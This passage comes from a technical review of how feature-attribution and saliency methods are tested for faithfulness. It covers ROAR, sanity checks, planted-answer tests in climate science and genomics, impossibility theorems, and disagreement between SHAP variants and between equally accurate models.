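A map can also do well in ROAR without containing any information about the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves this with two-pixel images. Each pixel is black or white at random, and the correct label is the colour of the first. A method that correctly reports which pixel a given network relies on will pick the second if the network relies on that one. A map that always picks the first pixel ignores the network, but it gets a better average score because removing the first pixel always removes the information needed to predict the label.

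Something similar happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the saliency maps before running ROAR. Blurring can't add information about the network, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be that blurring changes the shape of the holes. A network can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a large hole can remove a bird's whole head. On photographs of 200 bird species, accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels and 28% after removing one random rectangle of the same area.

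This may be part of why squared gradients did so well. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels all over the image. ROAD, a variant designed to reduce some of ROAR's other flaws, didn't solve this problem. Blurring improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Scrambling the model

Another approach is to change the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back to the input. After each step, they computed a new saliency map and compared it with the original. The scrambled network has lost what it learned, so a faithful map should change. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels. This network could only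 memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct ones.

Plain gradients passed both tests. *Guided backpropagation*, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked a lot like the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a model.

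With input times gradient and integrated gradients, the positive and negative scores changed almost as soon as the scrambling of the model's weights began, but a bird's outline remained visible for much longer. Both methods multiply gradients by the input or its distance from the baseline, so the picture shows through even when the gradients are meaningless. Anyone judging by eye could mistake such a map for a sensible explanation.

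Passing these tests proves little, however. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps have nothing in common. The tests therefore favour plain gradients, which are often noisy.

A faithful map may also change little when a network's later layers are randomised. If the first layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the later layers can't either, whatever their weights. Binder and colleagues scrambled only the later layers of an image network and found that LRP still assigned little relevance to the lake and still marked the outline of a fish. Some of them helped to invent LRP, which does poorly in Adebayo's test, but their argument doesn't depend on that. It is a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly changed even when every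 layer was random.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can test attributions on synthetic data, as climate scientists and genomics researchers have done. They choose a formula, use it to generate examples, train a model on them, and check whether the attributions pick out the features in the formula.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, did this for tables with 20 features, of which five or six determined the correct class. The hardest of the three tasks used a formula that relied mostly on products of features. On that task, SHAP gave 50% of its attribution to irrelevant features, integrated gradients 53% and LIME 63%. Spreading attribution evenly over all 20 features would have given the irrelevant ones 70%. LIME did much better on a linear formula, as expected, since it fits linear models. Katakam's own new method gave the least attribution to irrelevant features on all three tasks.

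This test assumes that the model has learned the planted formula. Katakam excluded examples that the network misclassified, since it may have used other features for those, but it may also have done so for some of the remaining examples. The network matched every training label, including the randomly wrong ones, so it must have memorised some noise, quite possibly using irrelevant features. An explanation that gives those features some credit could therefore be faithful. Katakam's method filters out the directions in which the network's gradients are usually small, which may bring its scores closer to the formula and further from the network.

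The "true" attributions also depend on how attribution is defined. For the two nonlinear formulas, Katakam computed them as input times gradient, measured from the average of each feature. Methods that divide the credit for a product differently, such as Shapley values, can score lower even when their attributions are exact by their own definition.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

In a *simulation* test, a person or a program sees an explanation and predicts what the model will do with a new or altered input. For example, if the explanation attributes a student's low predicted grade to absences, the person might have to say whether the model would predict a higher grade for a student with fewer absences. The test needs a control group that sees no explanations, since a teacher could guess many of the predictions from experience. Researchers also test language models' written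 explanations this way. A good result shows that the explanation contains usable information about the model, but a bad one may only mean that people found the explanation hard to read.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that even an idealised user who makes no such mistakes may do no better than guessing. This user sees only the attributions for one input and has to choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near that input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output".

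The theorem applies to methods like SHAP and integrated gradients that are complete (the scores add up to the change from the baseline output) and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. The feature must be able to take many values near the input, and the baseline must include values further away. Finally, the model must come from a family flexible enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks do. Then, for any way of turning the attributions into an answer,

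sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour, and specificity is the chance of recognising the second, each taken for the model where that chance is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

An example with one feature shows why. Take the input x = 1 and the baseline 0. The first model is f(x) = x. The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces the score to be 1 for both. But near the input, the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. The score depends only on the total change from the baseline, so it can't show how the output would respond to a further change in x. Linearity extends the example to models with more features.

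This result concerns the worst case, so the methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether explanations could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if changing it would make much difference. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images, where the researchers treated each pixel as a feature.

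The theorem does not apply to some questions. If the model is linear, all these methods give the right answer. The gradient also gives the right answer for a sufficiently small change to the input. For larger changes, the user can change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues did this to establish the correct answers for their experiments, using 20 altered copies of the input for each feature. SHAP used as many as 50,000 model runs for each table row it explained (up to 500 sets of features and 100 reference examples), and was usually less informative.

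They also calculate how many runs such a direct test needs to find out whether a feature matters. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user tries n random values within a distance δ. If the feature can change the output by at least ε, the chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features have to change together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, a chance above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. The user also needs to know L, which is difficult for a large network.

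### When the tests disagree

A method can pass one test and fail another. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly in tests that scrambled the model's weights, but clearly beat gradients and integrated gradients in tests that covered parts of the image with a blurred copy. In Katakam's study, the methods differed widely on planted answers. On two real datasets, ROAR scores for the same methods differed by less than 3%, and Katakam's own method came last on one of them. However, ROAR used a single ranking averaged over many people, so the two tests didn't measure quite the same thing.

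Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such conflicts can occur even when nobody makes a measurement error. Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three sets of attributions by three criteria:

- *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the change that the attributions predict and the actual change, here when one feature is missing.
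- *Sufficiency* is the drop in output when only the top two features remain.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when the top two features are missing.

| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each set of attributions does better on one of the criteria. Removing the first feature alone causes the largest drop in output, but the first and second features together can produce an output of only 1, while the second and third produce 7 without the first. The example proves that the criteria can conflict, but the paper doesn't measure how often they do in practice.

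Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An attribution could be a prediction of what happens when one feature changes, or a claim that certain features are enough to produce the output, and these need different tests. They argue that the explanation's purpose should determine which test to use. A biologist who plans to mutate one DNA base at a time would presumably want low infidelity for single changes. A chemist looking for a small fragment that keeps a molecule active would care more about sufficiency.

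A method can also be exactly right by its own definition and still be unsuited to its purpose. Shanklin and colleagues consider the letters in which American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy borrowing raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 each to credit history and borrowing, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the borrowing would lower the score by the full 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter.

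However, choosing a criterion to suit the purpose doesn't remove missingness bias, because all eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse depend on the model's output for an altered input.

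## Do explanations recover answers that are already known?

Scientists can test explanations most directly on problems whose answers they already know. They may have written the formula that generated the data, know the system's physical equations, or have located the decisive stretch of DNA by experiment. In such tests, attributions closely matched the known answer for a simple artificial climate but almost completely missed it for some DNA-binding proteins. Much of the error seems to come from the models rather than the methods that explain them.

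### An artificial climate

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a climate problem with a known solution. The inputs are maps of sea-surface temperature with 458 points, where each value is the deviation from normal for the season. The researchers generated a million maps at random, with the same correlations between places as in real monthly observations. (A million months of real observations would take more than 80,000 years.) A formula then turned each map into a single number, which could stand for the rainfall in some region:

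F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each C is a line with five bends. It passes through the origin, so a point with a normal temperature contributes nothing. The slopes are random, but neighbouring points have similar slopes. Because each C depends on only one point, the true attribution of point i, measured from a baseline of zero, is Cᵢ(xᵢ).

They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the other 100,000. The network accounted for just over 99% of the variation in the output (its R²), compared with 65% for a linear regression. They then explained every test prediction and computed the correlation between each attribution map and the true one.

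Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic form of LRP each had an average correlation of about 0.8, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad had correlations near zero.

The gradients did badly because they measure how sensitive the output is to each input, not how much each input contributes. Suppose C for one point in the sea is a straight line with a slope of 2. If the sea there is one unit colder than normal, it contributes −2 to the output, but the gradient is +2. The sea is colder than normal about as often as it is warmer, so the gradient has the wrong sign about half the time and the correlation averages roughly zero. In one test map, the eastern tropical Pacific raised the output, but the gradients there were negative.

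A common variant of LRP passes back only positive contributions, so it gives every feature the same sign as the prediction. In the same map, the Atlantic lowered the output, but this variant showed the whole ocean as raising it.

An additive formula is about the easiest possible test. No point's effect depends on any other point, so there is no shared credit to divide, unlike in x₁x₂ + x₁. Setting one point to zero removes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) from the sum. If the network had learned the formula perfectly, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values would all have recovered the true attributions exactly. Mamalakis and colleagues chose this form because its correct attributions are undisputed, and they acknowledge that it may not represent more complex physical problems.

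The gap between 0.8 and 1 for occlusion therefore comes from the network. A network can predict almost perfectly and still depend on individual points differently from the formula, because neighbouring points tend to warm and cool together. If the temperatures x₁ and x₂ at two points were always equal, 2x₁ would give the same predictions as x₁ + x₂.

The linear regression is an even clearer case. Input times gradient explains a linear model exactly, but the attributions had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth because the model approximated the formula poorly. For this reason, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) warn in *Finding the right XAI method* that a known answer is only an approximate standard for explanations of a neural network.

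The agreement among the four best methods is also less reassuring than it looks, because input times gradient and basic LRP are mathematically equivalent for a ReLU network like this one and so count as one result.

The good scores may not carry over to other networks either. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* repeated the exercise with convolutional networks, which scan a map with small filters. It found that gradients get noisier as a network gets deeper, and warned that in very deep networks the noise could make any gradient-based explanation impossible to understand.

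### A chaotic system with known equations

In real physics, variables interact. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore tested explanations on the Lorenz-63 system, a very simplified model of convection that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Three numbers describe its state, and they change as follows:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

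dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The products xz and xy make the system chaotic. Plotted in three dimensions, its path looks like the wings of a butterfly. The path circles in one wing, or lobe, and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. Near the crossing, a tiny change in the state can determine which lobe comes next.

The researchers trained a small network to predict the state a quarter of a time unit ahead from the current state, an interval that the ordinary simulation covers in 25 steps. The network's R² was 0.9999.

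To get the right answers for the explanations, they worked out from the equations how a small change in the starting state grows. If the state changes by (δx, δy, δz), the three rates of change shift by

10(δy − δx)

(28 − z)δx − δy − xδz

yδx + xδy − (8/3)δz

Following these shifts along the path for a quarter of a time unit gives nine numbers, the effect of each of the three inputs on each of the three outputs. Meteorologists call this a *tangent-linear model*. It doesn't involve the network, so it is an independent reference for the network's gradients.

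A gradient and an attribution measure different things, so a single reference would not be fair to all the methods. Higgs and colleagues built one for each family by putting the physical sensitivities into that family's own formula:

| Methods | Reference computed from the equations |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Physical sensitivity at the current state |
| Input times gradient, LRP | Physical sensitivity times the value of the input |
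| Integrated gradients, Shapley values | Average physical sensitivity on the line from the mean state to the current one, times the distance travelled |

Across 500 points, each family of methods scored best against its own reference. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, excluding the positive-only variant of LRP, but at only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs agreed with the matching reference 90% to 100% of the time and with a mismatched one 65% to 76% of the time. Signs are a weaker test because the equations largely determine them, whichever formula one uses.

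This result partly follows from the study's design. The software computes the network's gradients exactly, so any difference between them and the physical sensitivities is the network's error. The same is true of input times gradient and, apart from small numerical errors, of integrated gradients. Only LRP and Shapley values use a different formula from their reference, so only their mismatches could come from the method itself. The study does show that "the right explanation" depends on the question even when the physics is completely known. A meteorologist who compared integrated gradients with physical sensitivities would find a poor match and might wrongly blame the network.

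Summary scores can also hide how an input affects each output. When Higgs and colleagues added up the sizes of the Shapley values over all three outputs, y came out as the most important input. The scores for each output showed that much of y's importance came from its effect on z.

### Good forecasts with the wrong sensitivities

Higgs and colleagues found that the explanations tended to be more accurate where the network's forecasts were worse. They measured how unequally the system stretches small changes in different directions, which is most extreme in the unstable region between the lobes. As this inequality increased, the explanations from six of the seven methods came closer to their physical reference (rank correlations with explanation error between −0.46 and −0.80), even though the forecasts got worse (rank correlation with forecast error of 0.23).

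The reason is that a forecast in a stable region can be accurate even if the network has learned the wrong sensitivities. Suppose that in one of the lobes, raising x by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.01, but raises the network's output by 0.03. The sensitivity is wrong by a factor of three, but the forecast is off by only 0.02. Between the lobes, the same change in x might raise the true output by 1 and the network's by 0.9. The sensitivity is only 10% too low, but the forecast is off by 0.1. Training penalises forecast errors, so it corrects wrong sensitivities much more strongly in the unstable region.

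There are two reasons to treat this result cautiously. The rank correlation is only 0.23, so forecast quality and explanation quality have just a weak tendency to move in opposite directions. The measure of explanation error also compares the overall direction of the scores, so when one direction of stretching dominates, an explanation that gets it right will score well even if it gets the rest wrong. This may account for some of the pattern. The basic point still holds, because a network with an R² of 0.9999 had sensitivities that differed noticeably from the physics in some places, which its test score did not reveal.

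Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 "a best case" because nobody knows the exact equations for the real atmosphere at the scale of a weather model. Approximate references exist, though, because forecasters have long computed how sensitive physics-based forecasts are to their starting conditions. Higgs and colleagues describe two comparisons with such references, which had different outcomes.

In 2025, Baño-Medina and colleagues studied the storm Xynthia with both an AI model and a physics-based one. Both models' sensitivities identified the same narrow band of moisture as the main driver of the storm's growth. In 2026, Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast with a conventional weather model and found that GraphCast was about ten times too sensitive to moisture and lacked the expected sensitivity to conditions upstream. The gradients were numerically exact, so they accurately described how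 GraphCast behaved. If the conventional model is right, GraphCast had learned unrealistic physics.

### Finding binding sites in DNA

In genomics, the known answers come from laboratory experiments. A *transcription factor* is a protein that attaches to DNA and helps switch genes on or off. Most transcription factors prefer a particular short pattern of bases, called a *motif*. TBP, for example, prefers a pattern that includes TATA. If a model predicts whether TBP binds to a sequence, its attributions should ideally highlight this pattern.

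*Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) tested whether explanations recover known motif positions for five transcription factors. The study took three models already trained on large amounts of DNA (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3) and trained them further to tell bound sequences from unbound ones. The correct motif positions for more than 88,000 sequences came from UniBind, a database of binding sites.

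The transcription factors were chosen to make the test progressively harder. CTCF and MAX have strong motifs that any good method should find. GATA1's motif is short and varies a lot. SP1 often binds in regions rich in the bases G and C, while TBP tends to bind a motif rich in A and T, so a model might rely on the overall mix of bases instead of the motif.

The five explanation methods were integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME, DeepLIFT (the method that DeepSHAP builds on) and the *categorical Jacobian*, which measures how much changing one position affects the model's predictions at all the others. For a motif of length L, Zhou and colleagues looked for the stretch of L bases with the highest total attribution and computed

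overlap = bases shared by this stretch and the motif / L

If an 11-base motif starts at position 244 and the best stretch starts at position 247, they share 8 bases and the overlap is 0.73.

With Nucleotide Transformer v3, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 for every method, while for MAX and GATA1 it was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero for the vast majority of sequences with every method, even though the model classified 87% of the test sequences correctly for SP1 and 85% for TBP.

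The methods also disagreed with one another. Zhou and colleagues ranked all the positions in each sequence by the size of their attribution and compared the rankings. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME. The average correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was slightly below zero.

These correlations probably exaggerate the disagreement, because they also depend on how the methods order the positions that hardly matter. The top 20 positions are a better guide to what a biologist would see. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best, sharing about 13 of their top 20. Zhou and colleagues interpret this pair's score of 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, but the score is the number of shared positions divided by the number of different positions on the two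 lists combined.

### Did the methods fail, or the models?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the mix of bases interferes with the explanations for SP1 and TBP. But the models themselves may use the mix of bases instead of the motif, in which case a faithful explanation shouldn't highlight the motif.

The data make this plausible. UniBind marks a motif in 41% of the study's CTCF sequences, bound and unbound, but in only 11% of the SP1 sequences and 5% of the TBP sequences. If about half of the sequences are unbound, about 90% of those that TBP binds have no marked motif. Unless UniBind has missed most of the motifs, a model has to recognise these sequences by something other than a motif.

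Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, looked into this by training their own versions of HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 on the same five factors and explaining them with integrated gradients. They first worked out how much overlap a method would achieve by luck. For a motif of length L in a sequence of N bases, a randomly placed stretch has an expected overlap of about

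L / (N − L + 1)

On 512-base sequences, a random method would score 0.039 for the 19-base CTCF motif and 0.020 for the 10-base MAX motif. The true chance level is higher because the sequences are centred on binding sites, so a method that always pointed to the middle would do better. The table uses chance levels that account for this.

Han and Kim also trained a simple classifier that only counts short strings of bases, and compared it with the full model using the *AUC*, the probability that a classifier scores a bound sequence higher than an unbound one. Finally, they gave the model completely random sequences.

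| Factor | Average overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Model's lead over string counting (AUC) | Model's score for real binding sites | Model's score for random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.319 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.240 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.202 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.095 | 0.745 | 0.983 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.094 | 0.917 | 0.946 |

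For SP1 and TBP, the overlap is no better than chance, and counting strings works nearly as well as the full model. Random sequences score higher than real binding sites. Han and Kim conclude that the model doesn't use the motif, so the attributions aren't failing when they don't find it. G and C make up 58% of the bound sequences for both factors, so the supposed contrast between the two doesn't appear in the data. This is because the region around a TATA pattern can be rich in G and C even though the pattern itself isn't.

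This case is strong but incomplete. Counts of short strings can pick up pieces of a motif, so a good result from counting doesn't prove that the model ignores the motif. The random sequences aren't decisive either, because for MAX they score almost as high as real binding sites, yet the attributions often find the MAX motif.

Han and Kim also say that correcting for chance overturns the original classification of the five factors, because GATA1, which Zhou and colleagues included as a hard case, now comes second. But GATA1 already comes second in the uncorrected scores from Han and Kim's models, so the correction didn't cause the change. The correction is mainly useful for showing that an overlap of 0.01 contains no information.

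Even for CTCF, where the attributions did well, the deletion curve didn't fall steadily as it should have. When Han and Kim replaced bases with the neutral letter N, the average CTCF score fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 bases, then rose to 0.767 after 128. With every base replaced, the model still predicted binding, with a score of 0.596. The area under such a curve can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Running the model once on a fully masked sequence is enough to detect the problem.

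Nagai and colleagues point out that a misleading interpretation may come from a model that generalises poorly rather than from the interpretation method. They also report that DNA language models often represent the regions that control human genes less well than the field's standard models, which are trained directly on laboratory measurements. Zhou and colleagues tested only large pretrained models, so their results may be worse than a biologist would get with a standard model.

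### Gradients that point away from DNA

Some errors do come from the methods. One affects gradients whenever the input consists of categories, as DNA does. A model receives each base as four numbers, one each for A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the base that is present and 0 for the others, so an A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The four numbers add up to 1 in every input the model receives.

The model's output for impossible inputs is therefore arbitrary, but it still affects the gradient. Suppose someone adds this term to a model's output for one position:

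10 × (A + C + G + T − 1)

The term is zero for every real DNA sequence, so it changes no predictions, but it raises all four gradients at that position by 10. An attribution map could therefore show a large peak there that has nothing to do with biology.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this part of the gradient by subtracting the average of the four values at each position:

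corrected gradient for a base = gradient for that base − average gradient for A, C, G and T

If the gradients for the four bases at a position are (5, 3, 3, 1), their average is 3, and subtracting it gives corrected values of (2, 0, 0, −2). If the gradients are (3, 3, 3, 3), the corrected values are all zero, which makes sense because, to a first approximation, replacing one base with another there wouldn't change the prediction. The correction preserves the differences between the bases and takes one line of code.

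The problem is common. The researchers measured the angle between each gradient and the space of valid sequences. An angle of 0° means the gradient lies within that space, and 90° means it points straight out. The gradient (5, 3, 3, 1) has an angle of about 65°. In their networks, the angle was above 60° at 5% to 15% of the positions in a sequence, and above 30° at 20% to 40%.

To test whether the correction helps, they planted known motifs in artificial sequences of 200 bases and trained each of several networks 50 times from different starting points. The correction consistently brought the attributions closer to the planted motifs for plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and a related method. The real binding data had no known answer, so they used the average attribution map from 50 networks as a substitute. This is weaker evidence, because an average can preserve an error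 that all the networks share.

Majdandzic and colleagues recommend always applying the correction but say that it is not a "magic bullet". The change to individual maps can be subtle, partly because many of the large angles occur at positions with low scores. Nagai and colleagues, whose review shares an author with the original study, describe a source of noise that the correction doesn't address. Models are trained to predict accurately, not to be smooth, so a model's output may be very uneven around a given sequence. Its gradients can then be unstable even if it predicts well on new data.

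The correction also can't explain the failures for SP1 and TBP. In silico mutagenesis uses only valid sequences, so it doesn't need the correction, but it missed those motifs too.

### What genomics papers report

Most published studies would not have detected any of these faults. Zhou and colleagues found 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mentioned both interpretability and genomics. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extract how each paper used and checked its explanations. One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the extracted information 98% of the time.

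Of these papers, 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, which tests only plausibility. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested their interpretations with laboratory experiments. Most presented one to three examples in which the explanation matched known biology, and they typically didn't say whether other examples had failed.

These figures cover more than models of DNA sequences, because the search also included papers on proteins and gene activity. One of the search terms was "attention mechanism", which many papers mention only as part of a model's design. The low rate of laboratory tests is also less surprising in a field where many groups have no laboratory. The lack of reported failures is harder to excuse, since computing a score for every test sequence takes almost no effort.

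A few good examples are especially weak evidence in this field because results tend to be all or nothing. Han and Kim found that the overlap for a single sequence is usually close to either 0 or 1, so their average of 0.50 for GATA1 means that the attributions match the motif in roughly half of the sequences and miss it in the rest. With 10,404 GATA1 sequences, a researcher could fill a figure with perfect matches despite that many misses.

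## Do different methods and equally good models give the same explanation?

When the correct explanation isn't known, researchers can check whether a second method, or a second model that predicts equally well, gives the same explanation. In chemistry and materials science, the explanations often differ, even when the models' predictions are nearly always right.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores could not be compared between methods, so they compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

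The researchers turned these concerns into measures, such as

feature agreement = number of features on both top-k lists / k

They then compared six methods on several models, including a neural network that rates criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but it is a lenient measure here, because two random lists of five of the seven features share 71% of their entries on average. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

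Some of this disagreement arises because the methods compute different quantities. Plain gradients, which measure sensitivity, agreed well with SmoothGrad but disagreed with input times gradient and integrated gradients, which measure attribution. The two attribution methods agreed well with each other.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. They preferred a method because of its theory or recent publication (33%), because its result matched their intuition (32%), or because people generally use LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves testing the explanation on the model. Of the 14 participants who had seen explanations disagree in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measures such as fidelity.

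### Several sets of Shapley values for one prediction

One would expect methods that all aim at Shapley values to agree better. Lamens and Bajorath (2025) tested this in *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, using compounds active against ten target proteins, with 1,305 to 3,858 active compounds per protein. They added equal numbers of random compounds, which they presumed to be inactive. The models received each compound as a *fingerprint* of 2,048 bits, each of which is 1 if the compound contains a particular arrangement of neighbouring atoms and 0 if it doesn't.

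For each protein, they trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), a small neural network and two *support vector machines*, which classify a compound by its similarity to training compounds. The models' median accuracy was close to 100%. They explained each model once with the general-purpose KernelSHAP and once with a method made for that type of model: TreeSHAP for the random forest, DeepSHAP for the neural network, and, for the support vector machines, SVETA and SVERAD, which calculate exact Shapley values.

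| Explanations compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, both on the random forest | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP on one support vector machine and on the other | 0.94 |
| KernelSHAP on a support vector machine and on the neural network | 0.74 and 0.76 |
| Most other combinations | Low |

The random forest was the only model whose two methods gave similar explanations. For the other models, KernelSHAP's explanations were more like its explanations of a different model than like a specialised method's explanations of the same model. The specialised methods found little similarity between models, so the similarity between KernelSHAP's explanations may come more from KernelSHAP than from the models, although the models may use similar fragments.

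The methods also differed on how many fragments matter. With KernelSHAP, fewer than 20% of the bits (about 400) accounted for 90% of the attribution, compared with around 60% (1,200 bits) with the exact methods for support vector machines.

Two explanation methods can give a chemist opposite advice about the same compound. In their 2026 review, Lamens and Bajorath show a compound that a neural network correctly classified as active. According to DeepSHAP, one of its rings, an aminoisoxazole, supported the prediction, but according to KernelSHAP, the same ring opposed it. Drawings that mark these contributions on the molecule also can't show fragments the compound lacks, even though their absence can count for or against activity.

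### Why the values differ

One cause is sampling. KernelSHAP tries only a tiny random sample of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible sets of bits, so two runs on the same compound can give different results. Lamens and Bajorath think this is the likely source of KernelSHAP's instability. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because purely random errors would also have lowered the 0.97 for the random forest, unless SHAP values are much easier to estimate for forests, which rely on fewer fragments.

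Another cause is that KernelSHAP treats features as independent when it fills in missing bits, although the bits of a fingerprint overlap. If one bit covers everything within two bonds of an atom, and another covers everything within one bond of the same atom, a compound with the larger fragment also contains the smaller one. KernelSHAP's scores therefore partly reflect fingerprints that no molecule could have, because they include the larger fragment but not the smaller. Sułek, Klimczak and colleagues (2025) add in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bioactivity Prediction* that small changes in structure can cause large changes in activity, which makes it doubtful that a prediction can be split into a separate effect for each fragment.

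The version of TreeSHAP that Lamens and Bajorath used also assumes independence. The 0.97 therefore shows that two methods with the same assumption reach the same result, but it can't show that the assumption is harmless.

The methods also define their task differently, so their values don't add up to quite the same total. The SHAP methods fill in missing bits from the training data, whereas SVETA and SVERAD work directly from the similarity formula and give their values on a logarithmic scale.

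Despite their differences, all the methods found useful fragments. Lamens and Bajorath removed the lowest-ranked bits and retrained the models on the top 50, and the models still predicted moderately well. This is less surprising given that the fragments overlap so much that many different lists of 50 may contain nearly the same information.

They conclude that it is currently "essentially impossible" to prefer one method, and recommend running a general and a specialised method side by side. That seems too pessimistic for support vector machines. When they flipped one bit at a time and recorded the change in the prediction, the exact methods matched the effects of absent fragments in active compounds better than KernelSHAP. A chemist interested in single changes to a molecule therefore has some reason to prefer the exact methods.

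### Equally good models with different reasons

Exact calculation removes the sampling error, but the explanation still depends on which model the chemist trained. In *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations decouple feature attribution*, Roth and Bajorath (2024) calculated exact Shapley values for support vector machines with four *kernels*, which are formulas for the similarity between two compounds. All four kernels gave an accuracy of at least 0.95, but the Shapley values from different kernels showed only limited correlation. The same part of a molecule could count towards activity with one kernel and against it with another.

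Each of these explanations may be a correct account of its own model. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after the film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and together they form the *Rashomon set*:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

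Here ε is the extra error that the user is willing to accept.

Suppose two chemical fragments always occur together in the training data, so that x₁ = x₂. The models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ then make the same predictions on those data. For a compound with both fragments (1, 1), they all output 2. With a baseline of zero, however, the attributions are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, −1), so the second fragment is irrelevant, helpful or harmful, depending on the model. To tell the models apart, a chemist would have to make a compound with only the first fragment, for which they predict 2, 1 and 3.

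*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) measured how common such differences are on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons between models that made the same prediction, their SHAP feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings agreed much better between models of the same type than between models of different types. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rated a defendant as high risk, but the tree-based model gave most weight to earlier convictions and the linear model to age.

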